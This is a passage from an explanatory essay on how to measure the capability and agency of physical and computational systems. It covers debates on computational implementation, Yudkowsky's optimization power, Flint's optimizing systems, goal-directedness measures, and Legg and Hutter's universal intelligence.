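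Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He accepted that our purposes restrict which physical events can count as inputs and outputs, and argued only that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that relation. This worried people who thought that a mind depends on its internal organization, because it seemed to reduce that organization to behaviour. The result isn't a problem for measuring capability, where it doesn't matter how a system arrives at right answers. But measuring capability does require the restrictions on inputs and outputs, and Putnam's argument doesn't provide them.

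### Searle's wall

Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, with much less detail. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought this was a symptom of a deeper problem. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone describes it as a pump, but a voltage is a 1 or a 0 only because someone treats it as one. Symbols and programs are therefore not physical features like mass, and a physical state is computational only under an interpretation someone assigns to it. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar,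 but he denied that it would make computation independent of the observer.

If every physical system performs every computation, a measure of capability would give every system the highest score. If what a system computes depends on an observer, the measure might give different systems different scores, but it might also give the same system a different score when a different person examines it.

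### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock fails to implement the automaton because implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If an automaton's rule leads from A to B, a system that implements it must go between the corresponding physical states, from a to b, however it came to be in a. But the rock warmed from 10.2 °C to 10.3 °C only because the Sun was shining on it. If a passing cloud had kept it at 10.2 °C for another minute, it would have stayed in A instead of moving to B.

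The mapping also leaves out transitions that the automaton never made. Suppose the rule also takes C to D and D to C, although a machine that starts in A never reaches either. A system that implements the automaton must have physical states corresponding to C and D, and must move between them correctly if it is put in either one. Putnam's construction assigns no physical states to C and D. It reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

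Chalmers concedes that a rock could meet his stricter requirement for automata without inputs if it contained a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays at whatever setting someone gives it. Marks on the rock could serve as a dial. One setting can then represent the run that starts from A, and another the run that starts from C. Every system with these two parts implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, since they can only follow fixed sequences, like a wind-up toy.

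The requirement is harder to meet when an automaton takes inputs, because its next state then depends on both its present state and the input. An implementation must respond correctly to every combination of the two, including those that never occur. A rock with a clock and a dial fails because it would go through the same states whatever the input was. But Chalmers finds that a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output relation as the system. For example, if a dial and such a record are added to a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives, it also implements a machine that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

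That result is a problem for a theory of mind, because the two machines seem to have very different internal lives, but not for a measure of capability, because nobody can use either machine to find out whether a number is prime. A giant look-up table that stores a reply to every possible series of inputs is also a problem only for a theory of mind. Chalmers finds it troubling that such a table might be as conscious as a person, but a table with the right reply to every question can answer every question, whether the credit belongs to the table or to its compiler.

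To exclude these cases, Chalmers divides each internal state into components, as a computer's memory divides into cells, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must influence one another in the way the automaton specifies. These requirements still allow some false implementations, in which every region records the previous states of all the regions. With three regions, such a system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No realistic system could do this, but Chalmers would still like to exclude it in principle. He leaves finding the extra condition needed as an open problem.

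In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. This claim may matter for consciousness, since it seems odd that a person's experience could depend on events that didn't happen. But capability is what a system can reliably do, so what it would do on other inputs counts almost by definition. For example, a student who happens to write the correct answer to one sum may not be able to add.

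Other philosophers have tried to restrict the mappings themselves. Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, requires a physical state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the formal state it stands for. The warming rock fails because its temperature is too informative. If you know only that a two-state machine is in state A, you can't tell whether it is at its first step or its fifth, but if you know the rock is at 10.4 °C, you can tell it is at the fifth. Jack Copeland objects that Putnam starts with the computation and then cuts up the rock's history to fit it, so the person who builds the mapping does the computing.

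### Aaronson's waterfall

Copeland's objection matters most for inputs and outputs. Chalmers says there will generally be further restrictions on how a system's physical inputs and outputs map onto an automaton's, but he doesn't go into them. Without such restrictions, a system can respond lawfully to every possible input while its right answers come entirely from the code used to interpret its inputs and outputs.

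*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of a waterfall such as Niagara Falls, which turns each possible initial state into some final state. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states always lead to different final states. Let s₁, …, sₙ be n initial states, let t₁, …, tₙ be the final states they lead to, and let σ be any permutation (rearrangement) of the numbers from 1 to n. If we label each initial state sᵢ with i and each final state tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall computes σ.

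If n is 4 and σ turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 3, 1, 4, 2, one writes 3 on the first final state, 1 on the second, 4 on the third and 2 on the last. For chess, one can label each initial state with a position and each final state with the same position and a good move. The labels hold for all n initial states, including those that never occur, so requiring the right response to other inputs does not by itself exclude the waterfall. But labeling a million final states this way requires finding a million good moves.

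Aaronson argues that using the waterfall for help with a chess position would require an efficient procedure for turning the position into an initial state of the waterfall and for reading a good move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar amounts of time and memory without consulting it. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to solving the chess problem.

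Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One natural definition counts a problem as hardest if a computer that is given answers to it can solve all the others in polynomial time. Every problem meets this definition, because the computer can ignore the answers and solve the others on its own. One common repair is to limit the computer that translates one problem into another to a working memory of about log n bits for an input of n bits, or about 20 bits for an input of a million. Aaronson concludes that a claimed equivalence between chess and a waterfall means something only if the translator is too weak to solve either problem alone.

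### Attribution by the cost of translation

Aaronson's argument suggests a test for attribution, the judgement that a result came from this system and not from its surroundings or from the observer who interprets it. The test fixes a kind of problem, a standard of accuracy and a translator with known abilities. Let c₀ be the amount of work the translator needs to solve new problems of this kind unaided, and let c₁ be the amount it needs with the system, including the work of encoding each problem and decoding the result. The solutions are attributable to the system to the extent that c₁ is lower than c₀. The problems have to be new because otherwise the translator could store the answers in the rules for encoding and decoding.

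Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a person 100 single-digit multiplications and many additions. With a pocket calculator, it takes 22 key presses and copying out at most 20 digits, and the keys mean the same thing for every pair of numbers. To read the answer off the temperatures of a warming rock, the person would first have to do all the arithmetic to know how to label them. The calculator therefore gets most of the credit for solving the problem, and the rock gets none.

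A natural process can also count as helping to solve a problem. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka fed inputs into water as waves and used a perceptron, a very simple classifier, to read the pattern on the surface. Together, the water and perceptron could tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on, and could do some speech recognition. A single perceptron cannot do the first task alone, so the water contributed something that this translator lacked. Aaronson's conjecture concerns chess and may still be true, but it would be a mistake to assume that falling or rippling water can never help solve a problem.

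The comet also passes the test in one respect, since an astronomer can read its position through a telescope without calculating an orbit. But the astronomer can only read the answer once the comet gets there, so it's useless as a prediction. Time therefore has to be counted among the resources used, and the problem has to specify a deadline. The Sun still counts as able to light up asteroids under this test, because nobody has to interpret sunlight for an asteroid to be bright.

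The test is imprecise because the amount of work saved depends on the translator. The perceptron needed the water, but any ordinary computer could do the water's part itself. A strong chess program saves a beginner an enormous amount of work and saves a stronger program none, although it plays the same in both cases. One could specify a standard translator, such as the computer with a tiny memory, but the result would then depend on which standard was chosen.

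We also rarely know the minimum resources needed to solve a problem. Aaronson's claim about the waterfall is a conjecture, and nobody has even proved that the computer with the tiny memory is weaker than one whose only limit is polynomial time. In practice, we can compare the system only with the best known method.

The theory works best for problems of unlimited size. Chess on an ordinary board is a single finite problem, and Aaronson estimates that perfect play would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is fixed, ordinary chess counts as easy by the usual theoretical standard. The standard reply is that such large constants are uncommon in practice, so conclusions about boards of every size usually indicate how hard real ones are. This is a sensible working assumption, but it isn't a theorem and may not hold for a particular system.

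Single questions are even harder to handle, because the work needed to answer one unaided depends on which family of questions it is placed in. Aaronson uses the example of whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. This is hard for a person as a case of the general question about large numbers, but trivial as a case of the same question about numbers ending in 0. The work also depends on the format, since splitting numbers into their prime factors takes no work if they are already written as products of primes. Aaronson replies that every computational problem includes a commitment to a reasonable encoding, and that a description of a waterfall that contains chess solutions no longer describes only a waterfall. That seems right, but deciding which encodings are reasonable still requires judgement.

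A system can be useful even if its output is hard to read. If someone needs ten years to learn an alien mathematician's language, the first theorem takes more work to read than it saves, but the thousandth may take almost none. We should therefore count the work of learning a code, which is done once, separately from the work of using it on each problem. A code that interprets a waterfall's motion as chess moves never gets easier to use, because someone has to add a new label for every new position.

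### Interpreting a system as an agent

The cost test starts from a chosen problem. One can also start from the system and ask whether there is any problem it could sensibly be trying to solve. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give an exact criterion for this. They model the system as a machine whose next state depends, perhaps randomly, on its current state and an input, and whose output depends only on its state. They then ask whether someone can consistently interpret its states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs.

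The first half of the criterion comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. An interpretation assigns each state m of the machine a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states of an outside world. It also includes a model of how that world changes and produces inputs. Suppose the machine receives an input i and moves from m to m′. For every hidden state h′, the new belief must satisfy Bayes' rule:

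ψ(h′ | m′) = ψ(h′, i | m) / ψ(i | m)

The numerator is the probability, under the old belief and the model, that the world moves to h′ and produces the input i. The denominator is the total probability of i. Inputs that are impossible under the model do not constrain the machine.

One example from Virgo and colleagues is a counter that receives two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails, and stores only k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. The counter can represent beliefs about which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, and that both are equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on k and are 2ᵏ to 1.

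The same counter can equally well represent beliefs about two coins, one that lands heads three-quarters of the time and one that lands heads one-quarter of the time. A count of k then represents odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favour of the first coin. The table shows the belief in the heads-favouring coin under each interpretation.

| Heads minus tails | Coins at 2/3 and 1/3 | Coins at 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
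| −1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 27/28 |

Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule at every step, so no experiment on the counter's inner workings could show which is correct.

Biehl and Virgo add goals by using partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP is a problem in which someone has to choose actions without seeing the true state of the world, and in which each combination of state and action earns a reward. A machine solves a POMDP if its states pass the test for beliefs and its output ω(m) is always the action that the best policy π* selects for the belief ψ(m):

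ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

The best policy maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The machine never receives the rewards. Rewards and hidden states are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically.

As an example, Biehl and Virgo build a machine from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. According to Sondik's model, the world will then be in its first state with probability 0.45. The next input will be 1 with probability 0.9 if the world is in its first state and 0.4 if it is in its second. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of 0.405/0.625 = 0.648, and the machine's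 update rule also changes its number from 0.5 to 0.648.

This criterion rules out many interpretations. For machines with finitely many states, Virgo and colleagues show that a nontrivial interpretation is possible only if the machine can't make certain transitions. If random jostling can take a body from any state to any other after any input, its states can't represent changing beliefs about anything.

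Every machine can be trivially interpreted as solving some problem. A rock perfectly solves a POMDP with one hidden state and a reward for staying put, because it has nothing to learn and its only action is the best one. Biehl and Virgo propose to call a system together with its POMDP an agent, so the rock and its problem also count as one. Yet they require beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly, which excludes any system that only approximates it, as people presumably do. They offer the definition as one precise example of what an agent could be and don't claim that it is realistic.

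The criterion doesn't measure capability either, because an interpretation depends only on the machine, not on its real environment. If the counter's inputs came from a traffic light, it would still be a consistent reasoner about biased coins, but its beliefs would be useless. Applying the criterion also requires specifying where the machine ends. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) found no accepted formal method for doing this, even in the simplified universes he studied.

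### Choosing an interpretation

These results support part of Searle's claim. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton and that an observer can choose which to describe. Virgo and colleagues likewise say that a system's dynamics cannot determine the correct interpretation. They suggest that wider context might, such as a designer's intention or what evolution selected for. That could help with a thermostat or a squirrel, but nobody designed the Sun and natural selection didn't produce it.

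Once someone specifies an interpretation, whether the system satisfies it is a matter of fact, so interpretations need not be arbitrary. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed. A measure of capability can be independent of the person who applies it if it specifies the problems, the code and the translator's abilities in advance, though its scores will still depend on those choices.

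Giving each system its best score across all possible codes would avoid the choices, but it would also give the sunspots and the waterfall full marks. A more promising idea is to penalize complicated codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a proposal by Millhouse to prefer mappings for which a shorter program can turn the physical description into the computational one. The sunspot code for 100 questions needs about 100 bits to record its 100 separate choices, as many as the answers themselves contain. A code in which a rise always means yes needs only one bit. But a code's length depends on the language it is written in, so someone still has to choose a language.

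## Measuring how strongly a system steers toward an outcome

Interpretation is less of a problem when a system produces a state of the world, such as a finished house, instead of a symbol. We can then try to measure how strongly the system steered toward that state, but this requires deciding which states count as good and estimating how likely they were to arise without steering.

### Optimization power

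Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over what would happen if nothing were steering. The score of an outcome x depends on how improbable it is, under the baseline, to do at least as well:

optimization power = −log₂ P(outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

The result is in bits. Suppose ten on-off switches control a door, and only one of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings opens it. If the baseline makes every setting equally likely, the door opens with probability 1/1,024, and anyone who opens it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If eight settings opened the door, the probability would be 1/128 and the score 7 bits. Leaving the door shut scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky describes 20 bits as enough to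 hit a one-in-a-million target.

The score depends on the baseline, even if the person does the same thing. If the installer always sets nine switches correctly and the tenth at random, the door opens by chance half the time, so opening it scores only 1 bit.

The score also doesn't measure effort. Someone who tries all 1,024 settings gets the same 10 bits as someone who works out the right one from the wiring. A commenter on *Optimization* concluded that, unless we count time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, and so calls intelligence "efficient optimization". He considers natural selection stupid by human standards because engineers use far less time and material. Dividing by time alone would not be enough because, as a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out,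 speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold doesn't make it intelligent.

### A ranking that suits the Sun

Suppose we rank arrangements of matter by how closely they resemble a round mass of hot gas. The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atomic nuclei. As a baseline, suppose the nuclei are scattered independently through a region with 1,024 times the Sun's volume. Each nucleus then has a 1/1,024 chance of landing where the Sun is, which is worth 10 bits, so the Sun scores about 10⁵⁸ bits in total. Typing one particular million-character book on a 32-symbol keyboard scores only 5 million bits.

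The Sun's score falls close to 0 if the baseline instead starts with a cold, dense cloud of the same mass and includes gravity, because such a cloud will almost certainly form a star.

Readers of *Aiming at the Target* argued over a similar question. Yudkowsky had written that stars are neither optimization processes nor products of strong optimization pressures. One commenter suggested that stars do result from selection, since countless dust clouds never became stars. The reply was that picking one cloud out of a million supplies at most 20 bits, while natural selection involves repeated rounds of mutation and selection. If each generation kept the best of 1,024 variants, for example, 100 generations could accumulate up to 1,000 bits.

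The commenter who thought that stars maximize entropy production faced the objection that stars don't plan. He answered that the definition of optimization doesn't require planning, and another commenter had to be reminded that Yudkowsky counts evolution, which doesn't plan either. But the commenter who proposed stars also counted gas expanding to fill a box. Yudkowsky's formula gives the gas a score near zero, because the molecules are spread out in nearly all of their possible arrangements.

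Choosing the ranking of outcomes is harder than choosing the baseline. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating a system's goal and power shorten the total description of what happens. Naming the sequence as the goal takes 30 bits and saves only 30 in describing the flips, so supposing a mind doesn't shorten the description.

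The Sun easily passes this test, because "a round mass of hot gas" is a short description that rules out almost every other arrangement. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by also requiring that no better description avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, without attributing a goal to it. Gravity and gas pressure likewise explain why the Sun is round and predict its size and temperature. He accepts that this condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human brains in the same way, without needing to mention human goals. This is awkward for a measure of capability, because people would not become less capable if someone learned to predict them in this way.

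### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization without a preference ranking or a baseline. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from any state in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. Mathematicians call the target set an attractor. A reviewer noted that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system knocked into another part of the basin is starting again from there.

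Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². At each step it subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and continues toward 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 mid-run, it moves to 2.916 and keeps falling toward 1.414. Flint says any starting number will work, which is slightly too strong, because from −1 the program finds the negative root and from 30 its steps grow without limit. This fits his more general point that such systems reach their target only from a limited range of starting states.

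Most of his examples are physical.

| System | Target | After a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | The ball at the bottom | It rolls down again | Yes, weakly |
| The same ball with a robot whose goal is to get it there | The ball at the bottom | The robot can also lift it over barriers | Yes, more strongly |
| A tree with its soil and air | A fully grown tree | It regrows branches, or even its trunk | Yes |
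| Billiard balls in motion | None | They stop somewhere else | No |
| A satellite | None | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| The whole universe | Maximum disorder | It still tends toward disorder | No, or extremely weakly, because almost every state is in the target |

Yudkowsky's measure starts from the preferences of a mind or process. Flint instead considers the whole system, without dividing it into an agent and an environment. When a robot moves a vase in a room, the robot is clearly doing the optimizing and the vase is being optimized, but no part of a tree optimizes the rest. Flint compares looking for such a part to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

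He treats this division, which he calls duality, as a matter of degree. He also describes systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand and how large those disturbances can be. A third property, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different place, and giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

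### A star after compression

A star meets Flint's conditions, though it is not among his worked examples. Gravity pulls its gas inward while pressure pushes it outward. Suppose something squeezes the Sun evenly until its radius R is 1% smaller. The pressure needed to balance gravity is proportional to 1/R⁴, so it rises by about 4%. Squeezing heats the gas, so its actual pressure is roughly proportional to 1/R⁵ and rises by about 5%. The extra pressure pushes the gas back out, and after some oscillation the Sun settles near its old size. If the Sun is stretched instead, its pressure falls below what is needed to balance gravity, and the gas is pulled back in.

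The basin therefore includes many squeezed, stretched and stirred versions of the Sun, and the target is a narrow range of sizes and temperatures. A violent enough collision would push the Sun out of the basin by scattering its gas. In about five billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and swell up, but Flint allows for this by suggesting that we judge a system only up to a chosen time. Like the tree, the Sun has no separate part that does the optimizing, and like the ball, it is not retargetable.

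By Flint's definition, the Sun is an optimizing system, but a rock on a beach is not, because it merely stays as it is. Water running down a hill qualifies weakly, as the ball does. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Aiming at the Target* wanted a definition that clearly includes human minds, the chess computer Deep Blue and evolution, and clearly excludes both a resting rock and running water. Flint's definition excludes the rock but not the water. Someone replied in that thread that water would start to look like an optimizer if it avoided local low points and steered itself to the lowest place on Earth.

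Flint's definition of an optimizing system can't serve as a definition of capability. It includes the Sun, which is no counterexample to Flint because he doesn't claim that optimizing systems are intelligent. By his own account, it also excludes a neural network that identifies faces in images, because the network computes its answer in a single pass and isn't moving toward a target state. A commenter on his essay raised the same difficulty about a program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve directly. Such a program is useful because it doesn't have to approach the answer step by step.

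### Adding an object to an environment

Another commenter on Flint's essay proposed a way to measure what a single object contributes. A task consists of an environment and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment makes the whole an optimizing system for that target set. The object's performance depends on how fast the system reaches the target set and how much disturbance it can withstand, and its generality depends on how many tasks it solves and how diverse they are.

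This proposal comes close to defining general capability without an agent, since the object needs no goals, observations or actions. The face-recognition network, for example, could solve a task as part of a system that sorts photographs. The Sun solves the task of lighting up a region of dark asteroids, since adding it lights them up wherever they are, but adding it to a workshop with the parts of a chair doesn't produce a chair. The proposal counts only "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, which leaves the choice of tasks to human judgement.

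It also gives objects too much credit when the environment contains a person. The commenter noticed that an accounting program counts as solving the task of producing correct accounts, although its user does much of the work. They suggested requiring the system to keep working however the person behaves. This would keep the program from getting credit for the user's efforts, but it might also deny credit to a capable assistant that stops when its user tells it to.

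### The bottle cap and the liver

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) criticizes definitions of optimization that compare the world with and without a system. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Water is much more likely to stay in a bottle that has a cap, so the cap would count as optimizing the amount of water inside. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep the water in, rather than an optimizer.

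He concedes that the cap fails Yudkowsky's full definition, because describing its shape is simpler than describing it as an optimizer. His other example is a liver. A person without a liver could not live or earn money, and it's hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise its owner's bank balance. A liver is also too complicated to describe as just "a rigid object of a certain shape". But it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the bank balance.

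Flint replies that the capped bottle isn't an optimizing system, because its target set is no smaller than its basin. Water inside the bottle stays there, but a molecule placed outside doesn't return. He says that the person with the liver, together with the economy, is an optimizing system for making money, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing. This is a good answer about optimization, but it doesn't help determine what an AI program contributes to a company. The proposal about adding objects is meant to do that, but the liver is a counterexample, because adding a liver to a person who lacks one restores a system that makes money.

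A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on whenever an ordinary cap would, and also when people tried hard to remove it. The two caps might have the same effect on an undisturbed shelf, so distinguishing them would require comparing them in varied circumstances, as with the copying and blind agents.

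In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that comparing the world with and without a system can also miss real optimizers. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a table while a second robot waits to do so if the first one fails. The vase would end up on the table even without the first robot, so the comparison misses that the first robot put it there.

Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that people could identify an optimizer by reading a program, without the risk of running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

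### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He calls treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires "taking the intentional stance". Taking the physical stance, by contrast, means predicting what the system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone might "want" to reach the ground, but Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and this supposed desire doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the descriptions "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses AlphaGo's moves is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so saying that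 it "wants" to win at Go is a much simpler description.

They turn this into a calculation. A device is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with a tendency to choose the best actions for it. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the test, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, it chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. Both kinds of hypothesis allowed for occasional deviations. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation of the path.

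| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Indirectly to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A simple rule about turning predicts the path of the wall-following triangle far better than the assumption that it wants to avoid the walls. For the path that changed direction, the agent hypothesis scored better than the alternative only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, it scored 92.14, which was worse than the alternative.

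The probability that a system is an agent doesn't measure how well it pursues its goal. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but went straight to the magenta one. Yet the odds in favour of an agent are about 100,000 to 1 for the path to the blue balloon and about 900 to 1 for the path to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route there was strong evidence of a goal.

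The result also depends on the observer's assumptions about which devices and goals are plausible. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however clever the agent is. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

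In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also build on Dennett, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour compared with random guessing. To calculate their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), they first fix a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. They then find the most random behaviour that achieves each possible level of success. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting of these behaviours, minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly.

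Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's actual move is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and so does any system measured on outcomes it can't affect.

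A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could choose to make its score negative. Optimization power differs between the two mice. With random movement as the baseline, the mouse that gets the cheese exerts 1 bit and the mouse that avoids it exerts none.

The maximum MEG also grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten easy left-or-right choices perfectly can score 6.9, ten times as much as a mouse that makes one very difficult one perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and for that purpose it's reasonable for longer behaviour to provide more evidence.

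The Sun could get a perfect score on MEG. Suppose we treat "expand" and "contract" as its two options, squeeze or stretch it at random, and set the utility function to favour its normal size. The Sun expands whenever it is squeezed and contracts whenever it is stretched, so it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse. It scores this high because MEG compares goal-based prediction with random guessing, which is much less accurate than a prediction from physics. The Sun would look less goal-directed under the comparison by Orseau and colleagues, because a rule about pressure predicts its response at least as well as a goal does.

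A causal definition of agency by Kenton and colleagues seems better at excluding the Sun. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts an informal version, which covers systems that would adapt their behaviour if they were aware that their decisions influenced the world differently. If someone rewired a thermostat to switch on a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep calling for heat while the room froze, whereas a person pressing a button for heat would soon stop. The Sun is like the thermostat, because its gas would expand under pressure whatever the consequences. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that this approach only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, without measuring degrees of agency, and that someone has to label the parts of the causal model by hand.

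### Strong steering toward a single target

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so measuring it requires some way of combining scores from different domains. If the bits were simply added up, a program that exerts 100 bits at chess and none elsewhere would score higher than one that exerts 10 bits in each of eight fields, although the second is more general. The Sun's 10⁵⁸ bits would outweigh everything that people have ever done. A measure of general capability therefore has to limit how much any one task can contribute, for example by capping the reward in each environment before averaging.

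The reviewer of Flint's essay thinks that optimization counts as agency only if it also involves learning. An agent can steer a class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The reviewer argues that without this requirement, bacteria that spread an infection and a runaway rise in global temperature would belong in the same category as a dangerous AI, although they call for very different precautions.

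Retargetability may be more relevant to general capability than robustness is. If a system reaches one state despite every disturbance, we learn only that it can reach that state, whereas a system that we can redirect with a small change can reach others as well. But those other states may all be variations on one task, such as putting a vase in any of thousands of places or lighting up any of thousands of asteroids.

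## Scoring an agent over all computable environments

A cap on rewards stops one task from dominating the score, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) try to avoid making these choices by hand. They include every task that a computer program could set and weight each one by the length of the shortest program that sets it. The resulting universal intelligence score is a mathematical version of their verbal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

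### Building the score

Legg and Hutter needed a way to give goals to any agent. We can tell a person what to do, but a machine may understand no more language than a dog, which we train with rewards. So in their framework, the environment sends a reward with each observation, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

In one example, an agent guesses each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. An agent that always guesses one head therefore earns 0.5 per round on average. If the coins are biased, a better agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

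If an agent's score is the sum of its rewards, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying the reward in round i by 0.95ⁱ. But an agent that discounts at this rate hardly looks more than 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead.

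Legg and Hutter wanted a measure without an adjustable discount rate, so they allow only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. This value lies between 0 and 1, so even a feat like the Sun's 10⁵⁸ bits could count for at most 1 in its own environment.

The set E contains every computable environment. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. Random environments count as computable because a program can calculate the probability that a coin lands heads, even though it can't predict the toss. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because some have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. They think this matters little, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

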